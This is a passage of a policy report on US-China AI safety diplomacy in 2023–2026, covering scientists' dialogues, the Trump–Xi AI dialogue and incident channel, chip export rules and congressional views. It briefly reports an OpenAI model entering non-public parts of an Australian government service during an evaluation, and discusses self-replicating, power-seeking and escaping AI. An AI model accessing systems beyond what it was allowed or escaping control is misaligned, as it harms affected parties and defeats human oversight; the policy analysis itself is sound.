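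Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Il Sole 24 Ore. The governments knew about the meetings. According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state institutions, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. The people building China's most advanced models at those companies therefore did not hear the Americans' concerns directly.

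### Did the experts bring about the Lima sentence?

Participants differ about how much credit the talks deserve for the presidents' agreement in Lima. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden who later led the American team, said that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and were proud that the presidents endorsed it. A later Brookings commentary goes further, saying that the dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision over five years. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, traced the agreement to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the glossary came out only three months before Lima and none of its first six terms specifically concerned nuclear weapons.

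The experts could have had some influence, because they agreed on the principle at least seven months before Xi accepted it. But the US government already held that position, so if the experts contributed, it was probably by helping Chinese officials get used to an American proposal.

No public source shows who took the idea to Xi or his advisers, or whether they would have refused it without the talks. Official negotiations ran for more than a year and could explain the result on their own. Sun Chenghao, whose Tsinghua centre co-hosts the dialogue, describes the Lima agreement in the 2026 collection without crediting the dialogue. He calls Track II a "supplementary channel".

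The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 suggest that the unofficial talks had not had much influence, because after almost five years of them, officials still had no shared idea of what to discuss. Brookings had published a list of topics for the Geneva meeting a few weeks earlier, including military AI, cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

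The experts may have done more to get the official talks started. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the agenda at Woodside without Track II, because officials first had to feel comfortable recommending it to their leaders. China-US Focus also says unofficial talks laid an important foundation for official ones. This is plausible, though ChatGPT had come out a year before Woodside, and by then most governments wanted to talk about AI.

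### Did they bring about the 2026 dialogue?

The case for influence is weaker for the new government dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to start when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry credited the two leaders' own discussions, Geopolitechs reports. When Hass and Edelman discussed the decision at length a few weeks later, they did not claim that their dialogue had led to it. Hass thought that AI-aided cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing topics.

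The London scientists met a month before the summit and asked governments to recognise a "common threat". Scott Bessent spoke of "common threats" in September, but the phrase is too ordinary to prove a connection, and a month is little time to influence a summit. Sun also points out that both governments had promised to cooperate on AI after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025.

Another group, made up of former officials, academics and business people, met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October that year. They discussed AI, semiconductors and better communication between the two governments, and drew up recommendations, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Proposals for official talks were therefore available well before May 2026. But no public source shows that Trump, Xi or their staff took the idea from any of these groups.

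A simpler explanation is the cyberattacks that worried Hass, since governments tend to act on a danger once they have seen it. In the week of the summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024" for AI diplomacy.

### Influence inside China

The scientists may have had more effect on Chinese rules than on either summit. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. He founded the series, so he is not a neutral judge, but the timing is consistent with his claim. The Beijing signatories warned in March 2024 about AI that copies itself or seeks power, and six months later China's first AI Safety Governance Framework listed both dangers.

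They could easily have found these ideas elsewhere, since researchers had discussed them for years. Chinese leaders can also hear such warnings from their own scientists. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI.

The evidence on companies is mixed. Zhang Peng signed the red lines two months before his company, Zhipu, joined the Seoul safety commitments. ByteDance's head of research also signed the red lines, but ByteDance did not join the original Seoul group.

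### Four objections

Organisers of unofficial talks can choose people who are likely to agree. The four founders of IDAIS were worried about AI before they met as a group, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a sceptical minister would react. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, but Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS.

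The security talks are a better answer to this objection, because their participants do disagree. In one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that weapons should be 75 per cent safe. When the Americans objected to a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked, "What's the cost of that? One dead American?" The American who told DefenseScoop the story said the official may have been joking.

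The Chinese participants also have ties to the state. Fu was a vice foreign minister, and two government employees, from CAICT, signed the Shanghai statement, so that meeting was closer to Track 1.5. American participants say these ties are useful because a message can reach Beijing only through people whom officials trust. One of them, who assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting intelligence, doesn't mind because a spy's report would deliver the message faster. But Chinese participants may accept only wording that their government already likes, in which case an agreement confirms Beijing's position without changing it.

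A third complaint is that the statements set red lines without any means of enforcing them. The scientists tried to fix this in Venice, and in Shanghai they proposed an international body to coordinate standards and verification. But the statements commit only the people who sign them. Bowman signed both, and Anthropic still used AI to help build better AI. The red line on self-improvement also allows self-improvement with "explicit human approval", so a company could comply by having someone approve each step.

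Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these talks to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Those conferences had no power of enforcement either, but the article credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, has a stake in the comparison because it co-hosted the Venice meeting and helps fund the Brookings dialogue. The comparison is still a fair answer to anyone who expects a scientists' statement to work like a treaty.

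Finally, contact with Chinese experts can be risky. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers need to be able to take part without fearing political or reputational consequences, or trouble with later travel. American politicians who face voters have more reason to worry, although there is little direct evidence that anyone has lost support over such talks. Organisers usually respond by keeping the talks private. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years, and they have usually met in third countries. But privacy makes the talks' influence harder to check, and Americans who distrust China may find secret talks more suspicious than public ones.

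### Who takes part from each American party

The Americans with government experience lean Democratic. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass worked on China policy in Obama's White House. Three of the IDAIS signatories, Ed Felten, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dan Baer, also served in the Obama administration. Most of the other American signatories are professors or work for companies and non-profits. No serving American official or member of Congress signed any of the first four statements, although staff of a Chinese government body signed one.

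The links to Republicans are weaker. Kissinger, who was secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, was the strongest link, and nobody of similar standing in the party has obviously replaced him. Shanahan ran the Pentagon's AI centre during Trump's first term, but as a career officer, not a political appointee. Schneider works at Hoover, which has close ties to Republicans, but her own politics can't be inferred from that.

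The Brookings dialogue began during Trump's first term and has continued under both parties, so such talks can continue under a Republican administration. It is less clear whether Republican policymakers hear about them. The Thailand group briefed Pentagon officials in the Biden administration, but public accounts do not describe similar briefings for Trump's second administration or for Republicans in Congress. Sun thinks Trump's wish to be known as a peace president could help extend the Lima principle.

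## How has the Trump administration responded?

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump's second administration described a race for global dominance in AI and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. By the end of September 2026, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. But the administration continued to compete with China, and in November it tightened its controls on AI chips in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

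### From the Action Plan to Beijing

Three officials signed the introduction to the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They wanted American companies to build faster and to sell American AI to allies. The plan described China mainly as a competitor whose access to chips and influence in international bodies Washington should limit. It also included research on how to control AI systems, and government tests of whether frontier models create national security risks. The administration therefore already accepted that advanced AI could do serious harm, but it saw no need for joint limits with China.

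In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a dangerous model, Anthropic's Mythos, mainly as an American advantage. Mythos is very good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who repair computer systems and people who attack them. The Miami Herald reported that Bessent called it a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China, though he put that lead at only three to six months.

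A month later, Bessent was treating such models as a danger too. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. He said Washington and Beijing were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, but he did not think they would be talking if China were ahead. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world".

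Advocates of the shared-threat message usually argue that a common danger is a reason to talk no matter which country is ahead. Bessent made the American lead a condition for talks. There is some logic in this, because a country with a lead can be careful without falling behind, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But a Chinese official might suspect that the talks were meant to keep China behind.

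Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May to meet Xi Jinping. AI got surprisingly little attention, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, even though Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, joined the trip at the last minute. Accounts of the meeting mentioned "standard guardrails", but The Next Web pointed out that the two governments had not publicly agreed what these would cover. American officials said privately that they were considering regular talks on AI risk, but they had no schedule, working group or signed text.

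Beijing made the first clear announcement of the talks. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis. If alarm about AI had driven the American side, it would probably have announced the talks itself.

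Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. CSIS calls such comments from a president unprecedented. The exchange was franker than the one at Lima, but it was about the two governments hacking each other rather than a danger they share.

### The September agreement

Trade talks prepared the way for the Washington summit. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. They discussed trade and investment, as well as AI-related issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

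In 2026, the US treasury secretary took up AI with China in the eighth round of a trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024, when security officials and diplomats led the American side.

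Trump's own remarks that week were less encouraging. On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The only guardrail he named was the Department of Justice. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) compares these posts with Bessent's proposal and concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent.

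Prosecutors are a weak guardrail against the dangers in this debate. They can charge someone who has used AI to commit a crime, which may deter some misuse, but they can do little about a system that accidentally escapes its makers' control or a hacker in another country. Trump was also wrong about China's position, at least as Xi stated it later that day, when Xi called for AI that stays under human control.

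Late on 25 September, the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese government's list of eight results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two versions agree on nearly everything about AI but use different names for it.

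| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The term could mislead people who follow the safety debate, because the administration uses it for all AI. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" might therefore focus on ordinary chatbots. Neither list of results includes any limit on how capable AI may become.

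AI has a modest place on both lists and is seventh on the Chinese one. The White House also announced Chinese purchases of American coal and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Some analysts still thought the AI channel might matter most in the long run, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but the analysts it cited valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

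### What an alert would involve

The presidents agreed that there should be a channel but settled almost nothing else about it. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still had not settled those questions or specified who would staff the channel or what a government should do when it received an alert.

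These details would matter if an American company's AI model entered non-public parts of a service run by China's health ministry. A similar incident occurred in Australia in June 2026, when one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a government service that publishes Medicare statistics. The model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached any individual's records.

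U.S. officials would first have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China. The model entered a foreign government's computers without permission but apparently did no damage. If the two governments set the threshold low enough to include such cases, each would regularly be telling its rival about its own companies' security failures. With a high threshold, officials would have no practice using the channel until something terrible had happened.

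If Washington did send the alert, a Chinese official would have to decide whether to believe it, since an American spy agency caught in the same computers might also blame an AI model. The experts who met in Thailand had the same problem with their invented weapon. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

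An alert would be easier to believe if it came before the Chinese had found the intrusion themselves, or if it included technical evidence. But such evidence might reveal how the model worked or how the company had tested it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would give officials some practice before they needed to trust each other in an emergency.

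In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each country should send delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts. They blame the failure of the Geneva talks partly on the lack of this combination. The 2026 talks had very senior leaders, but trade negotiators may not be the right people to judge whether a model escaped by accident.

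### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the administration's fullest statement on AI as a shared threat on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

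This went further than the September agreement, because testing before release is meant to prevent incidents. But Bessent was describing what he expected to discuss, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics.

Bessent qualified the message in the same speech, saying that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and that their interests "will not always coincide". He did not offer a joint limit on AI development. Of the four claims in the shared-threat message, he comes close to accepting the first two and accepts part of the third, since he wants China's help in managing incidents. He does not accept that the United States should develop AI more slowly as part of a deal.

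AI was only one topic of the speech. Bessent devoted much of it to tariffs, farm goods and the trade deficit, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the AI channel alongside the new boards for trade and investment. The Associated Press story on the speech, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026), does not mention AI, so Americans who read only that story would not have learned that their government now speaks of AI as a danger it shares with China.

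Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi wanted closer coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Chinese state media used the term "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words.

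Bessent's claim that the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions does not appear in that account. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons than the Lima sentence, but it is weaker because the Lima sentence appeared in both governments' readouts. AsiaOne reports that Bessent insisted in his interview that competition would not affect the understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua used that phrase, and it would mean little without a list of the guardrails.

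The next exchange of the AI dialogue was due in November. The South Korean news agency Yonhap took this to mean the Shenzhen meeting. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date.

### Two months of mixed signals

Between mid-September and late November, Trump and his officials made statements that could support either message, sometimes within days of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Towards cooperation or safeguards | Towards racing or fewer rules |
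|---|---|---|
| 14 September | | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 20 September | Bessent speaks of "common threats" and proposes incident alerts | |
| 22 September | | Trump rejects a "globalist scheme" at the UN |
| 24 September | | Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the channel | |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" | He adds that they must not leave the US far behind China |
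| 10 November | Bessent describes shared risks and testing before release | He warns against illusions about China |
| 19 November | Trump says AI's "bad elements" need careful management | Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation"; the new chip rule takes effect |
| 20 November | Bessent reports the understanding on military AI | He says that American laboratories must keep their lead |

The "hoax" remark comes from the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), and the remark about guardrails comes from Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) covers what Trump told foreign leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day he met Xi. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Trump's opposition to global rules there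 with Xi's call for U.S.-China coordination on safety.

Despite their apparent contradictions, these positions could form a fairly coherent policy of talking to China about accidents and misuse while leaving developers alone. Trump objects to international bodies with power over American AI and to rules that slow American companies down. A phone line to Beijing is neither of these, and a promise to keep humans in charge of major military operations does not bind any AI company.

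The "hoax" remark is harder to reconcile with the rest of the administration's response. A president who thinks AI could not destroy humanity may still want an incident channel because he worries about hackers and faulty weapons, but he has no reason to accept a verified pause, since the argument for one depends on the danger he dismisses. Trump moved towards accepting safeguards between September and November, but he did not say he had changed his mind about the danger to humanity. His condition in November, that guardrails must not leave America far behind, is close to Amodei's position on how far to slow down.

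### The November chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to close a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

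The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access completely. The rule is clearly based on the race message, in which the United States widens its lead by holding China back.

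But American policy on chips has not been uniformly strict. The administration lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Chinese buyers had placed few orders by November, and Bessent said this was because Beijing wanted to build its own chip industry. He thought the Chinese were probably "many years behind" in that effort.

Experts disagree about whether such controls damage safety talks. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, quoted by Domino Theory, argues that a strategy that presents Chinese progress as theft and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Triolo was criticising Anthropic's policy paper, but his argument applies equally to the administration. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider trading looser controls for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls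 out of the dialogue so that officials can discuss technical risks without reopening their most divisive dispute.

The November meeting offers limited evidence that Beijing does not make looser chip controls a condition for AI talks, at least while the talks require so little of it. Washington announced new curbs on Monday, and on Thursday Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. He had wanted looser chip controls when he came to Washington in September, so the timing must have annoyed him. A request for a larger concession, such as giving inspectors access to Chinese laboratories, would be a much better test. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to strain the truce between the two countries.

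### Differences inside the administration

Bessent is the official most willing to say that dangerous AI threatens both countries. He is also firmly committed to the American lead in AI, which he presents as the reason talks are possible and the best defence if they fail. As treasury secretary, he hears about AI from banks that fear hackers, and he manages the economic relationship with China. Both give him a reason to want stable communication with Beijing, and an official who worked only on AI might not have those reasons.

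Kratsios accepts dialogue but worries about where it could lead. Before the Beijing summit, he wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September he spoke of avoiding shared risks with China. After the Washington summit, he wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. His position leaves room for agreements between the two governments, but it rules out the kind of international body that the scientists at the Shanghai meeting wanted, and probably the UN-led framework that Beijing prefers.

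Bessent had publicly described differences over chip restrictions between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's, which issues the chip rules. After Shenzhen, Bessent played them down, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Trump probably does make the decisions, so the policy could change quickly if his view did.

David Sacks was the most dismissive of catastrophic risk while he advised Trump on AI. In August 2025, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He reasoned that the leading models were staying close together in ability, whereas people who feared superintelligence had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. He also defended selling some Nvidia chips to China so that its companies would keep depending on American technology. Sacks has since left the post, and the evidence he relied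 on has changed. Amodei's essay of September 2026 was about AI systems that help build their successors, the process Sacks thought was failing to appear.

### Why did the administration start talking?

Officials may have come to accept that the danger is real. Bessent's remarks support this, since between April and May he went from describing a model as a lead over China to citing the same model as a reason to repair the banks' software. The work with the banks is especially good evidence, because it had nothing to do with pleasing Beijing and the Treasury would not have undertaken it if officials thought AI-aided cyberattacks were imaginary. The American position also became more definite after the summer's incidents. In May, Washington was slower than Beijing to announce a dialogue, but in September Bessent proposed the alert system.

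AI may instead have become one more item in a wider easing of relations. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and planned a fourth meeting in December, and both governments needed results to announce each time. A dialogue and a phone line are easy to agree on because neither government has to give anything up. Trump spoke warmly of Xi throughout and told him in Shenzhen that the two countries would "never" have a problem while both men were in charge, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy to build trust. He was referring to agriculture and counted AI among the harder subjects, but an incident channel is much closer in difficulty to a farm deal than to a treaty on superintelligence.

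The easing of relations explains well why the talks were placed inside trade negotiations, why the wording was vague and why there was no agreed definition. It explains less well why the subject was AI incidents, when the presidents could have announced another purchase of soybeans. Relations were also not uniformly friendly. Around the Beijing summit, the State Department sanctioned Chinese companies that had supplied Iran with satellite images, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. The administration also tightened the chip controls three days before Shenzhen, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted friendlier relations.

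Bessent and the officials around him seem to have accepted that misuse and accidents could hurt the United States, and easing relations gave them an opportunity to raise this with China. They have shown much less sign of accepting that people could lose control of superintelligence. Bessent's phrase about human judgment comes closest, but he attached no limit to it, and Trump called the extreme version of the fear a hoax. Advocates of an incident channel, or events, have therefore persuaded the administration, but advocates of a joint slowdown have not.

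Domestic politics may also have played a part. Trump needed something to show farmers after Republican losses in the midterm elections, and many members of Congress want stricter chip controls than his administration has adopted (see the next section). Pressure from Congress may help explain the timing of the chip rule, but neither pressure required a dialogue on AI.

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expect to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If officials kept staffing the incident channel and answering its calls after the truce collapsed, that would be strong evidence that both governments want the channel for its own sake. It would be most useful then, because an unexplained intrusion by an AI model is most likely to look like an attack when the two countries are already in a dispute.

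## How have Republicans and Democrats in Congress responded?

In September 2026, 29 House Democrats and 17 Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to discuss AI safety with China. No Republican signed either letter. Party is still a poor guide to individual members' views, because some Republicans support narrow talks and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a prominent Democrat, distrusts them. Members who have spoken on the subject take four main positions, and some hold more than one.

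| Position | Democrats and allies | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries must cooperate on catastrophic risks | Gregory Meeks, Chris Van Hollen, Bernie Sanders (independent) | James Lankford comes closest |
| Talk, but keep the American lead and the chip controls | Gregory Meeks, Andy Kim | Jim Banks |
| Talks are likely to help Beijing | Richard Blumenthal | John Moolenaar, Pat Harrigan |
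| Regulate AI at home and leave China aside | Richard Blumenthal, Lori Trahan | Josh Hawley, Jay Obernolte |

### Cooperation as a necessity

The House letter contains almost the whole shared-threat message. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and his colleagues wrote to Marco Rubio and Scott Bessent on 18 September that the two nations are "vulnerable to the same AI risks". They wanted talks on "the dangers that neither country can manage alone" (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Their examples were a deadly pathogen and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so they were thinking mainly of misuse. They asked for shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between the two countries' researchers.

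Five days later, senators led by Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, went further and asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on how companies develop and test advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They also wanted technical ways to check compliance, and noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to agree on verification. In excerpts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they argued that whatever guardrails the two countries develop will become the global standard. They added that talks should not delay safeguards at home.

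More than a third of Senate Democrats signed the letters, but only about one in seven House Democrats did. The summit that week produced the crisis channel but no red lines or pause. The letters probably did little to bring about the channel, because Bessent had been discussing guardrails with Beijing since May.

After the midterm elections, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, made a simpler version of the argument. He said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (quoted in Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). One can accept this without trusting Beijing or believing that AI could kill everyone. But it does not follow that Beijing objects to rogue agents hacking American water systems, so the argument supports exchanging warnings and safety methods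 better than it supports a joint limit.

Senator Lankford of Oklahoma comes closest to this position among Republicans. In May he told Semafor that the two countries needed dialogue to reach "some kind of international agreement", because China would face threats to its culture just as America would. He was describing a danger to both countries, but not a catastrophic one.

Outside Congress, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wanted the September talks to cover loss of control explicitly and to start discussion of how to slow AI development. It did not expect a treaty.

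### Talking from strength

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the most careful case for limited talks in a letter to five administration officials on 13 May, the week Trump was in Beijing. He thought it "wholly appropriate" to raise AI with the Chinese (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). But he rejected a "grand bargain" or anything like arms control, because the Communist Party has a long record of breaking its commitments and AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

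Banks takes loss of control seriously. He wrote that there are "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, and he asked when companies should have to report a model that tries to copy itself out of their computers. Yet he also wants the United States to be the first to build AI that is better than humans at AI research. Amodei and China's Framework 3.0 both warn about much the same development, so Banks wants America to be first to reach what may be the most dangerous point in the race. The lead he wants to extend is also fairly short. Axios reported that month that a Commerce Department analysis had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

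Banks proposed a test for choosing what to discuss with China. If a policy would be in America's interest even though China might cheat, it is worth asking China to adopt it too. A rule that companies must report escaped models would pass, because it protects Americans whatever Beijing does. Locks on nuclear weapons would have passed in the 1960s for the same reason, but a pause would fail.

Banks's test guards against deception, but it also rules out the agreements that would make the most difference. In terms of the earlier game, he in effect assumes that p, the chance of Chinese caution, is zero, in which case Washington should always speed. His test ignores inspections that could raise p or limit the damage from cheating.

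Many Democrats who want talks also want to limit chip sales to China. Meeks said at a hearing in January 2026 that he was "alarmed" by the administration's chip exports, and he has a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips, as Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. Kim, a New Jersey senator and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was "not opposed" to a dialogue but wanted to see the details. He and Van Hollen signed a letter accusing Trump of trading away export controls for quick deals, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. Representative George Whitesides signed the House letter on AI talks. Two months earlier, he had joined the Republican chair of the China committee in opposing American purchases of Chinese memory chips (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026)).

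These Democrats and Bessent therefore agree that the United States can hold talks while restricting technology. They differ over how strict the restrictions should be, and the Democrats often want stricter ones.

### Talks as a trap

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is the best-known sceptic. Before the September summit, he urged Trump to make no concessions and to redouble efforts to keep American AI and chipmaking technology from China, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). On 10 November, the day Bessent described shared risks in New York, Moolenaar warned an audience in Washington about the "real limits" of dialogue. In remarks the committee published as *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026), he said the CCP "would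 just love dialogue dialogue dialogue" while it carried on as before.

Moolenaar was speaking about relations with China in general. His argument works well against a long negotiation in which Washington holds back while waiting for a result, but an incident channel does not require it to hold back. He also did not ask Trump to end the talks, and said it was good that the president was building a relationship.

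Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, gave a reason more specific to AI, telling Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Joint technical work does risk leaks, though Bucknall and colleagues found the risk much smaller for shared protocols.

Moolenaar credits his committee's success to its support from both parties, but its members agree mainly on the message that the United States is in an AI race with China. In April 2026 the committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings, however, testified there that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government. He supported export controls but called them "only partial solutions", because they slow China in the near term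 while spurring it to build its own chips. If Chan is right, Beijing would give up less than Americans assume by accepting a limit on superintelligence, and it may also have thought less about the danger.

Members have written letters about AI talks, but they have voted on chip controls. In April 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export controls with support from both parties, including a bill against the theft of American AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China. In the Senate, Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Tom Cotton had sponsored a resolution in November 2025 on keeping advanced chips from China (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, 2025). At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties again supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*,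 2026). A year after the Coons–Cotton resolution, Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass export-control legislation in a television interview (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Conservative think tanks support this side of the debate. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) advised Trump not to trade American leverage on technology for "tactical stability". A witness told the Foreign Affairs Committee, in testimony published by the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), that AI will determine whether America and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" lead in nearly all technologies. Someone who believes this values winning alone so highly that a warning about accidents will not easily outweigh it.

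### Sanders and the Chinese scientists

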